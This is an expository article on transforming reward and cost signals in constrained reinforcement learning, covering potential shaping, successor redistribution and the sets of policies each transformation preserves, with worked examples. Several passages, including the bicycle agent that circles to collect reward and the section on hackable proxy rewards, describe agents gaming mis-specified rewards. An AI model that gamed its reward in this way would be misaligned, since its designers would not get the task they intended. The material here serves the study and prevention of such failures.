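# Transforming Reward and Cost Signals Without Changing Which Policies Are Acceptable

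## Rewards, costs and acceptable policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical feedback on its behaviour. Where safety matters, part of that feedback is a safety signal, a reward or cost that measures how safe the behaviour is. Designers rarely get this signal in a convenient form. A person supervising a robot tends to stop it when something goes wrong, without grading every movement before that. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, call this stop-feedback. Each unsafe run gets one label, at the step where it ended, which doesn't show which earlier actions led there. Finer labels take more work to collect, so Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn a cost from judgements on whole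 trajectories instead of single states. In other cases, no fixed number fits every situation. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car that leaves its lane. The seconds outside the lane are easy to count, but the same swerve may be acceptable at low speed around a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road.

A designer in this position often replaces the signal with one that is easier to learn from and cites a theorem that nothing is lost. In the classic result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the optimal policy is preserved under potential shaping, which adds a bonus for moving between states equal to the difference in some function of those states. Gelo and colleagues spread each stop label back over the steps before it and call the change "lossless in theory", because the same policies stay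 within the safety budget and the same policy is best among them. These are two different guarantees. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish reward's role in defining the task from its role in supplying "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. A lossless transformation changes the bread crumbs but not the task. Judging whether a transformation is lossless therefore requires an exact definition of the task, and designers do not all define it the same way.

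### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) write the reward as R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Many other papers leave out s′. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

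A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and randomised otherwise. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward of the first step. Discounting makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the second step adds 9 to the return.

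Two functions describe how well a policy does. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π. The action-value function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Each determines the other:

Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)]

Vπ(s) = the average of Qπ(s, a) over the actions a, weighted by π(a | s)

The expectation E is taken over the possible next states. Many learning algorithms estimate these functions from data, so the form of a signal affects how easily they learn, even when it doesn't affect which policy is best. J(π), the expected return from the start, measures the performance of a whole policy.

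### Costs and a budget

A constrained decision process (called a "constrained Markov decision process", or CMDP, in most papers) adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d. The cost has its own value and action-value functions, defined by replacing the reward with c. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs from the start. Although the constraint defines the problem, many algorithms handle it by subtracting the cost from the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

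One reason to keep the cost separate from the reward is that a budget on the cost directly defines safety over a whole trajectory. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is more natural in many applications, including robot motion planning and financial engineering, than defining safety over particular states and actions. Papers differ on whether to discount the cost. Gelo and colleagues define the constraint on discounted costs, whereas *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the rewards but adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps. With discounting, a late collision uses up less of the budget than an early one, while an undiscounted sum counts both the same.

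### The two-route example

The following example applies these definitions to a problem small enough to work through by hand. An agent takes either a short or a long route from a start state to a goal. Each route takes two steps, γ is 0.9 and the budget is 0.5. The agent incurs its cost on the first step and receives its reward on arrival, at the second step. All other rewards and costs are zero.

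| Route | Reward on arrival | Return | Cost of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 |
| Long | 8 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.2 |

The agent has only one choice to make, so a single number describes any policy: p, the probability of taking the short route. The action values at the start are 9 and 7.2 whatever p is. The expected return and expected cost are

J = 9p + 7.2(1 − p) = 7.2 + 1.8p

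C = 1p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

The cost stays within the budget when 0.2 + 0.8p ≤ 0.5, or p ≤ 0.375. The return rises with p, so the agent's best choice within the budget is p = 0.375, which gives a return of 7.2 + 0.675 = 7.875.

### Four meanings of "acceptable"

Abel and colleagues proposed treating a task as a set of acceptable policies. The designer first decides which policies are acceptable, then looks for a reward that conveys this decision to the agent. They restrict the set to deterministic policies, but constrained problems need a wider definition because the policy that earns 7.875 above is randomised. With randomised policies included, a designer could mean any of four sets by "acceptable policies".

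The optimal policies are those with the highest J(π), ignoring costs. The example has only one, p = 1, and its cost is twice the budget. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes exactly which sets of policies can be the set of optimal policies for some reward. They are the sets formed by listing permitted actions for each state, with at least one per state, and including every policy that uses only listed actions. A reward of 0 for each listed action and −1 for any other makes exactly those policies optimal. Any mixture of optimal actions is therefore also optimal, so no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

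The feasible policies are those with C(π) ≤ d, however little reward they earn. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses the same definition for problems with several costs, each with its own limit. In the example, the feasible policies run from p = 0 to p = 0.375, and no reward has exactly this set as its optimal policies. The policy p = 0.2 uses both routes, so any reward that made it optimal would make both routes optimal. Then p = 1 would also be optimal, but it exceeds the cost limit. A theorem about optimal policies therefore does not apply to feasible ones without further argument.

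Calling a feasible policy "safe" can mislead, because a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* points out. At p = 0.375, three runs in eight take the short route and cost 1, and the other five cost 0.2, for an average of exactly 0.5. A designer who objects to the three high-cost runs needs a different constraint. Low and colleagues require a trajectory to be acceptable with at least a chosen probability, 0.9 in their experiments. If a run in the example counts as acceptable when its own cost is at most 0.5, their rule allows p up to 0.1. A cap of 0.5 on the cost of every step is stricter and rules out the short route entirely. Chow and colleagues describe stepwise caps as convenient for existing algorithms but conservative, and here the cap lowers the return from 7.875 to 7.2.

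The best feasible policies have the highest J(π) among the feasible ones. Safe reinforcement learning usually aims for these policies, and *CSPO* (2026), which presents a training algorithm for constrained problems, states its goal in these terms. In the example, the only best feasible policy is p = 0.375. A deterministic agent would have to take the long route every time and would give up 0.675 of return. Constrained problems typically require randomisation, but only a limited amount. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal one that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, the agent in the example needs one extra action in one state.

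The best feasible policy also depends on where runs begin. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows this with two states, left and right. An agent on the left may stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward whose expected value must not be negative. An agent already on the right earns 1 on both, and only the first step counts. If 80% of runs start on the left, the best feasible policy stays there with probability 0.75. If 60% do, the probability falls to one third. Without constraints, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every start. Szepesvári adds that engineers may still want a deterministic policy, since a random decision is hard to explain or to account for. But deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient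 general method exists. For randomised policies, the same question can be answered by solving a system of linear inequalities.

Finally, a designer may accept every policy whose return is within some tolerance ε of the best, but must specify whether "best" means the optimal return or the best feasible return. With ε = 1 measured from the optimal return of 9, the acceptable policies in the example are those with p of at least 0.444, none of which is feasible. With ε = 0.5 measured from the best feasible return, and the budget still in force, they run from about p = 0.097 to p = 0.375. The designer can also set a separate tolerance on the budget. Allowing an expected cost of 0.6 would admit every policy up to p = 0.5.

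Abel and colleagues show that the tolerance changes which sets of acceptable policies a reward can express. Suppose an agent visits two states whatever it does, and can choose action A or B in each. Let AB be the policy that picks A in the first state and B in the second. The designer accepts AA, AB and BA but rejects BB. No reward makes exactly the first three optimal, because if AB and BA are both optimal, then B is an optimal action in each state, so BB is optimal too. A reward that gives slightly less for B than for A ranks BB below the other three, so a suitable ε accepts those three and rejects BB. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and tested which ones a reward could express. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, but the tolerance often made it possible to express sets that exact optimality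 could not.

Some sets of acceptable policies also cannot be expressed under the tolerant reading. If the designer accepts only AB and BA, the returns of those two policies add up to the same total as the returns of AA and BB, so no single reward can rank both AB and BA above both AA and BB. Constraints can separate them. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts the discounted number of times the agent uses B, which with γ = 0.9 is 0 for AA and 10 for BB, and requires the count to lie between 2 and 8. Both mixed policies meet this requirement. Miura proves that constraints can separate any finite lists of acceptable and unacceptable deterministic policies, with at most one constraint per unacceptable policy, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same expected discounted visits to every state and action. The other solution is to change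 the states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites later work by Abel and others in which a simple procedure for constructing states removes the difficulty. For instance, if the state records the agent's last action, the agent can be rewarded for switching actions.

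## Deciding what the transformation must preserve

A claim that a transformation is lossless is incomplete without a statement of what it preserves. It might preserve the set of optimal policies, the ranking of all policies, the policy that a particular algorithm learns, or a person's preferences between runs. A different class of transformations preserves each of these, so a designer who needs one of them but relies on a theorem about another may have no guarantee.

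### Grouping rewards by what they determine

Skalse and colleagues give a general way to compare such guarantees. Let f(R) denote any object that a reward function R determines, such as its set of optimal policies. The invariance partition of f groups together reward functions that yield the same object. A replacement signal is lossless for that object exactly when it is in the same group as the original.

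The framework comes from reward learning, in which a program infers a reward from data such as demonstrations. Even unlimited data can only narrow the reward down to a group, because every reward in the group would have produced the same data. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a purpose g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

Every group of f must lie inside a single group of g. A designer can use the same condition to check whether a theorem about f also gives a guarantee about g. The condition holds whenever g can be computed from f. For example, the optimal policies are those at the top of the ranking of all policies, so a transformation that preserves the ranking also preserves the optimal policies. A transformation that preserves only the optimal policies may change the ranking, because knowing which policies are optimal doesn't determine the order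 of the rest.

For the action-value function Qπ, the groups follow from its definition. Rearranging the equation that links it to the value function gives

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Qπ(s, a) − γE[Vπ(s′)]

In a known environment, the action values of a known policy therefore fix the average reward for each state and action, and nothing else about the reward. Skalse and colleagues introduce a name for the changes that keep these averages, "S′-redistribution", or successor redistribution. R₂ is a successor redistribution of R₁ if

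E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a.

Suppose an action leads to a collision with probability 0.01, and the designer assigns a penalty of 100 for a collision and nothing otherwise. Replacing this with a penalty of 1 for every outcome is a successor redistribution, because the expected penalty is still 1. Transitions that never occur have no weight in this average, so the designer can change their rewards freely. If the signal depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.

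Successor redistribution leaves the expected cost of every policy unchanged, but it can change the cost of every run. In the collision example, 99 runs in 100 cost nothing and one costs 100 before the redistribution, and every run costs 1 afterwards. This doesn't affect whether a policy meets a budget on expected cost, but it can change whether the policy satisfies a rule like that of Low and colleagues, which requires a run to be acceptable with a chosen probability. If a run is acceptable when its cost is at most 0.5, the action produces acceptable runs 99% of the time under the original cost and never under the new one.

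### The optimum and the ranking below it

The set of optimal policies survives a much wider class of changes than the action values do, the optimality-preserving transformations. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. The designer may choose any Ψ and then fit R₂ to it. Since some action attains equality in each state, Ψ(s) is the largest value that the left side takes in that state. Only the optimal value function for R₂ has this property, so Ψ must be that function, and the actions that attain equality are the optimal ones under R₂. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function for R₂ serves as Ψ. No other transformation preserves the optimal set.

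Adding a third route to the two-route example shows how much this class includes. The scenic route has a cost of 0.2 on its first step, like the long route, but its reward on arrival is only 5, for a return of 4.5. Suppose the change raises that reward to 9. Let Ψ be 9 at the start and 10, 8 and 9 on the short, long and scenic routes. At the start, the short route attains equality (0.9 × 10 = 9), and the long and scenic routes fall below it, at 7.2 and 8.1. The short route is still the only optimal choice, so the change is optimality-preserving. Under the budget of 0.5, however, the best policy for the new reward takes the short route in three runs out of eight and the scenic route in the other five, whereas the best policy for the original reward took the long route in those five. Measured by the original reward, the best policy's return falls from 7.875 to about 6.19.

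A designer with a budget therefore needs the transformation to preserve more than the optimal policies. So does a designer whose algorithm may stop early, which is why Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the entire order of policies. That order can also change when the reward is adjusted to suit a new discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) constructs a new reward that has the same optimal policies at one discount factor as the old reward has at another, and gives an example in which the ranking of the other policies changes.

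The 2023 catalogue left open which transformations preserve the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) answer this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if you can turn one into the other by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. These operations can only multiply every policy's expected return by the same positive constant and add the same amount to each. Raising the payment on the scenic route does neither, because it raises that route's return relative to the others. If the cost and budget don't change, neither does the set of feasible policies, so any change to the reward that preserves the ranking also preserves the best feasible policies.

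Other changes to the reward can also leave the best feasible policy unchanged. Suppose that policy uses the whole budget d, and the designer adds k times the cost to the reward, where k is positive. Every feasible policy gains at most kd, and the best one gains exactly kd, so it remains the best. In the two-route example, the designer could add ten times the cost to the reward, and p = 0.375 would still be the best choice within the budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is best under constraints. Besides adding potentials, a designer may add positive multiples of any cost whose budget the policy exhausts, and may lower the reward of actions that the policy never takes. A reward changed in these ways can strongly favour unsafe behaviour, so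 it is suitable only if the training algorithm enforces the constraint.

### Policies trained with an entropy bonus

Many algorithms don't look for an optimal policy in the ordinary sense. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are, which encourages exploration. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)),

where Q is a version of the action-value function that includes the bonus, and a larger β means a smaller bonus. Only potential shaping and successor redistribution preserve this policy. A potential subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, and the subtraction cancels when the probabilities are normalised to add up to 1.

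Even scaling the rewards now changes behaviour. In the two-route example with β = 1, the action values differ by 1.8, and the agent takes the short route with probability 0.858. Doubling all rewards raises that probability to 0.973 and the expected cost from 0.89 to 0.98, although the ranking of policies by return does not change. Halving β undoes the effect. Rescaling a safety penalty in this kind of algorithm is therefore lossless only if the entropy bonus changes with it.

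*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite problems to general state and action spaces. The result depends on entropy, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a choice between two actions worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes them with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, and changing the gap between the rewards changes both probabilities. With a penalty on the squares of the probabilities instead, the agent always takes the second action, and lowering the reward of the first by any amount has no effect. A constraint can also remove the sensitivity. If the second action may have a probability of at most 0.75, an agent with the entropy bonus chooses exactly 0.75 for any gap of about 1.1 or more.

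### Preferences between runs

A designer may also use the signal to compare runs, for instance to select recorded trajectories for training. The transformation must then preserve how expected return ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only transformations that preserve this ranking are positive scaling, potential shaping with a potential that is equal on all initial states, changes to the signal on transitions the agent can never reach, and combinations of these. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function up to positive scaling and an added constant.

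The condition on initial states is needed because a potential Φ subtracts its value at the starting state, Φ(s₀), from the return of a whole trajectory. If two runs begin in different states and have returns of 5 and 3, a potential of 4 at the first starting state and 0 at the second changes the returns to 1 and 3, which reverses the preference. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that for any two lotteries whose starting states have different distributions, some potential reverses the preference between them. This problem doesn't arise when comparing policies, because they all face the same distribution of starting states and so the potential subtracts the same amount from each policy's expected return.

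Successor redistribution isn't on the list. In the collision example, it gives the same cost to the run with the collision and the run without it, so the two become tied.

### Why the order of outcomes is not enough

A weaker kind of transformation preserves only the order of individual outcomes, so worse events still have higher costs. Skalse and colleagues define a zero-preserving monotonic transformation as one that keeps all transitions in the same order by reward and leaves zero at zero. Designers often make such changes by clipping large costs or compressing them with a logarithm, but these changes do not, in general, preserve the optimal policies.

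Suppose one policy has a 0.01 probability of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, while another always costs 0.9. Their expected costs are 1 and 0.9, so the second policy is slightly better. If the designer clips all costs at 1, the three possible costs (0, 0.9 and 100) stay in the same order, but the expected costs become 0.01 and 0.9, and the risky policy now looks better. Any cap below 90 has this effect. Clipping at 1 also makes the risky policy feasible under a budget of 0.5, which both policies originally exceeded.

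The same thing can happen without randomness, because returns add up rewards over time. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single state, where one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is worth as much as taking the first action twice. Only multiplication by a positive constant preserves that tie and all other comparisons between sequences of actions.

For the same reason, error-free rankings can be a poor source for a safety cost. A person who ranks the three outcomes above gives the same answers whether the disaster costs 100 or 1. Noisy rankings can, surprisingly, contain more information. In a common model of human judgement, the probability of choosing trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 is

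exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are their returns and β here measures how reliable the judge is. Close cases then produce more mistakes, and the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. But this relies on unlimited data and on people making errors in just this pattern.

When each decision has a single scored outcome, as when a language model receives one reward for a complete answer, preserving the order of rewards does not always preserve the policy. Training usually also penalises the model for departing from a reference model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) converts each answer's reward to a quantile between 0 and 1 and shows that, as this penalty becomes very weak, a broad family of strictly increasing transformations leads to the same policy. With the penalty at a fixed strength, an increasing transformation can change the goal of training.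 *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs one that makes training for average transformed reward equivalent to training for the best of k answers. It stretches differences between the highest rewards and shrinks those between the lowest, so the model has little incentive to improve its worst answers.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Preserving the full ranking of policies is a strict requirement, and a designer might settle for a replacement that ties some policies the original ranks differently but never reverses their order. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return on one reward and lowers it on the other, and unhackable otherwise.

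Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, a replacement reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more. The two-room replacement also becomes hackable if policies can involve chance. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 on both the true reward and the two-room replacement. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 1 on the true reward and 0 on the replacement, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

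The general theorem is just as restrictive. If two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, either they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is short if policies may depend on the past, because the agent can then pick one of two policies at random at the start and follow it throughout. If two rewards with non-constant returns never conflict, some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. Consider mixtures that use the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any policy matches the mixture with λ = x on the first reward and the mixture with λ = y on the second. If x and y differ, the mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which is a conflict. So x equals y for every policy, and the two rewards rank policies identically.

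A longer argument covers policies that depend only on the current state. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either, since the theorem applies to any set that contains a small region of policies varying in every direction. For finite sets, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem, Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove instead that every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the earlier theorem by requiring that the policies' discounted visits to states and actions not all lie on one line. The original two-route example violates this condition because its policies differ only in p. Any reward that distinguishes them therefore ranks them in increasing or decreasing order of p.

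These results set a strict standard for a simplified safety signal, but failing it doesn't mean that training will go wrong, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable even if the only conflict involves policies that training would never find. Laidlaw and others have since proposed a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, the replacement reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the replacement produces a policy worse than the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that such a replacement may be arbitrarily wrong in states and actions that the reference policy never visits, and that a strongly optimised agent may well exploit these errors.

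### Matching the transformation to the object

The table lists the permitted changes for a fixed, known environment. The last two rows combine the results above with the effect of a potential on expected cost. The potential subtracts its average value over the starting states from every policy's expected cost, so that average should be zero if the budget is unchanged.

| Object to preserve | Permitted transformations | Are these the only ones? |
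|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes |
| Ranking of all policies | Potentials, successor redistribution, positive scaling | Yes |
| Policy trained with a fixed entropy bonus | Potentials, successor redistribution | Yes |
| Action values of a given policy | Successor redistribution | Yes |
| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories | Potentials equal on all initial states, positive scaling, changes on unreachable transitions | Yes |
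| Exact return of every trajectory from the start | Potentials equal to zero on all initial states, changes on unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Feasible set, when the cost changes and the budget does not | Successor redistribution, potentials that average zero over the starting states | No |
| Best feasible policies, when only the reward changes | Potentials, successor redistribution, positive scaling | No: a policy that uses the whole budget also stays best if the reward gains a positive multiple of the cost |

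## Adding a potential to the reward

Almost every row of this table permits potentials. Designers use them to give a learner frequent hints about a distant goal, because other hints can change the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

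Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates this failure with a line of four positions leading to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, an agent that steps forward and back again gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and can repeat this forever, whereas an agent that reaches the goal receives 100 and stops. Adding a penalty of 3 for each step back removes this gain, since the two steps then total −2, as they did before the bonus. These bonuses and penalties are differences in a potential with values 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line.

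### Why a potential cancels

With a potential Φ, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of three steps, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only the first and last remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, the shaped return is

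G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the middle term shrinks to zero. Averaging over runs then gives

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The same argument applies to a sum that starts later, in state s with action a:

Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in s drops by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Since these equations hold for all policies, a policy within 0.1 of the optimum stays within 0.1 of it.

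### The converse and its limits

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For every bonus that isn't a difference in potentials, there is some environment, with some original reward, in which the bonus changes the optimal policies. The bonus may still be harmless in the designer's environment.

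If the agent can choose which state comes next, a short argument shows that a bonus F preserves the optimal policies for every original reward only if F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ. When the original reward is zero, every policy is optimal. F must keep them all optimal, so they must all have the same value from any given state s, which we can write as −Φ(s). Moving from s to s′ earns F and then γ times the value of s′, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the form above. A bonus of any other form must therefore favour some policies over others that are equally good. A small enough original reward that favours the other policies then makes the agent choose wrongly.

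The scenic route from the previous section shows that a reward change can preserve the optimal policy in one environment but not in another. Raising the route's reward on arrival from 5 to 9 isn't potential shaping, but the short route remains optimal, so the change belongs to the wider class that Skalse and colleagues describe for a known environment. If roadworks close the short route, however, the agent takes the scenic route, now worth 8.1, over the long one, worth 7.2. Under the original reward the scenic route is worth only 4.5, so the long route is better, and potential shaping would have kept it ahead.

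Designers often know only part of how an environment works. On a grid, for example, they may know that an agent can't jump between distant squares but not know where the walls are. The original converse doesn't cover this case because it allows for every conceivable transition. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves a stronger version. Suppose that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Then bonuses derived from bounded potentials are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies for every original reward and all dynamics consistent with what the designer knows.

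### Conditions for the proof

In a task that never ends, an unbounded potential can change which policy is best. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent can either stop at once, earning 0.5, or walk forever down a corridor, earning nothing. The potential is 1 at the start and 0 after stopping, and it grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each step down the corridor. Shaping then adds 0 to the reward for each step and −1 for stopping. The shaped return is −0.5 for stopping and 0 for walking, so walking now looks better. This happens because γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays at 1 for the walker, however large n becomes.

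Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner. Suppose two neighbouring states have potentials of 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9 throughout, moving to the second state adds 9 and moving back adds −10, which is discounted to −9, so a round trip adds nothing. If the designer leaves γ out of the shaping term, the first move adds 10 and the return still adds −9 after discounting, so a round trip adds 1. The agent can then gain reward by going back and forth.

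When runs end, n is finite and the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. The agent's actions affect where and when the run ends, so this term can change which action it chooses. Suppose one action ends the run immediately with a reward of 1, and another ends it immediately with a reward of 2. The final state reached by the first action has a potential of 5, and all other potentials are zero. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and 2, so the agent now chooses the worse action. Any γ above 0.2 has this effect.

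This happens because the proof and the program handle endings differently. In the proof's infinite sum, the agent stays in the final state forever. If that state has a potential of 5, each further step adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted sum of these terms cancels the 4.5 gained on entry. A program that stops the run on arrival never adds them.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) solves the problem by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. In the example, this restores the rewards of 1 and 2. Grześ had earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the final step instead, but this only moves the problem back a step. Suppose the potential of 5 belongs to a room just before the first ending. Entering the room adds 4.5, and without a shaping term on the last step, nothing cancels this addition. Keeping that term and setting the ending's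 potential to zero makes the last reward 1 − 5 = −4. The discounted total from the start is then 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

The rule also applies when a time limit cuts a run short. The state where time runs out counts as terminal for that run, but it keeps its usual potential in runs that continue through it.

Even a constant potential needs this correction. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to the reward at every step, which encourages the agent to prolong the run. Setting the final potential to zero makes the last step add 10 instead of 1. The discounted total of the added rewards is then 10 for a run of any length, so the potential gives the agent no reason to delay.

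### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training proceeds. Devlin and Kudenko allow this by making it depend on time:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent arrives in s at time t and in s′ at time t′. The sum telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀), so the optimal policies stay the same even if the potential keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated this by training agents with random potentials that never stabilised.

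When a potential changes over time, the next shaping term must subtract the potential the state had when the agent entered it. Suppose a state has a potential of 5 when the agent enters, and the designer raises it to 7 before the agent leaves. The next term must still subtract 5. If the program subtracts the current value of 7, the terms don't cancel and a penalty of 2 remains. The proof also assumes that runs never end and that the agent chooses actions based on the differences between their values, as most learning algorithms do. Grześ notes that the zero-potential rule for runs that do end also works with changing potentials.

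When several agents learn together, the guarantee applies to Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Shaping preserves the set of equilibria but can change which one the agents reach. It may also change how a single agent explores. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's initial action values, but no initial values can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes over time.

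None of this determines how fast a designer can safely revise the potential in practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training and describes the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability as unresolved.

### Potentials on actions

Sometimes a designer has advice about an action, such as braking before a junction, and not about a state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe how Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to actions in 2003. The shaping term becomes

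F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The reward for a step therefore depends on an action the agent takes after it, which the usual R(s, a, s′) does not allow. A variant uses the previous action instead.

The sum still telescopes, but the remaining term now depends on the action:

Q′π(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 2, and the advice gives them potentials of 4 and 0. The agent learns each action's worth minus its potential, or −1 and 2, so if it picks the action with the higher learned value, it rejects the better one. It must add the potentials back before choosing, which restores 3 and 2 and preserves the optimal policies. In 2015, Harutyunyan and others combined action potentials with time-varying ones to accept arbitrary advice. A 2022 paper that Harutyunyan co-wrote showed that this method doesn't always preserve the optimal policies.

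### Corrected exploration bonuses

When rewards are rare, designers often give the agent a bonus for exploring, for example when it reaches states it finds hard to predict. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation. These bonuses can distract the agent from its task. In the standard example, an agent keeps watching a television that shows random images because it can never predict the next one. The bonuses usually depend on the agent's training history, so they don't fit the form Φ(s).

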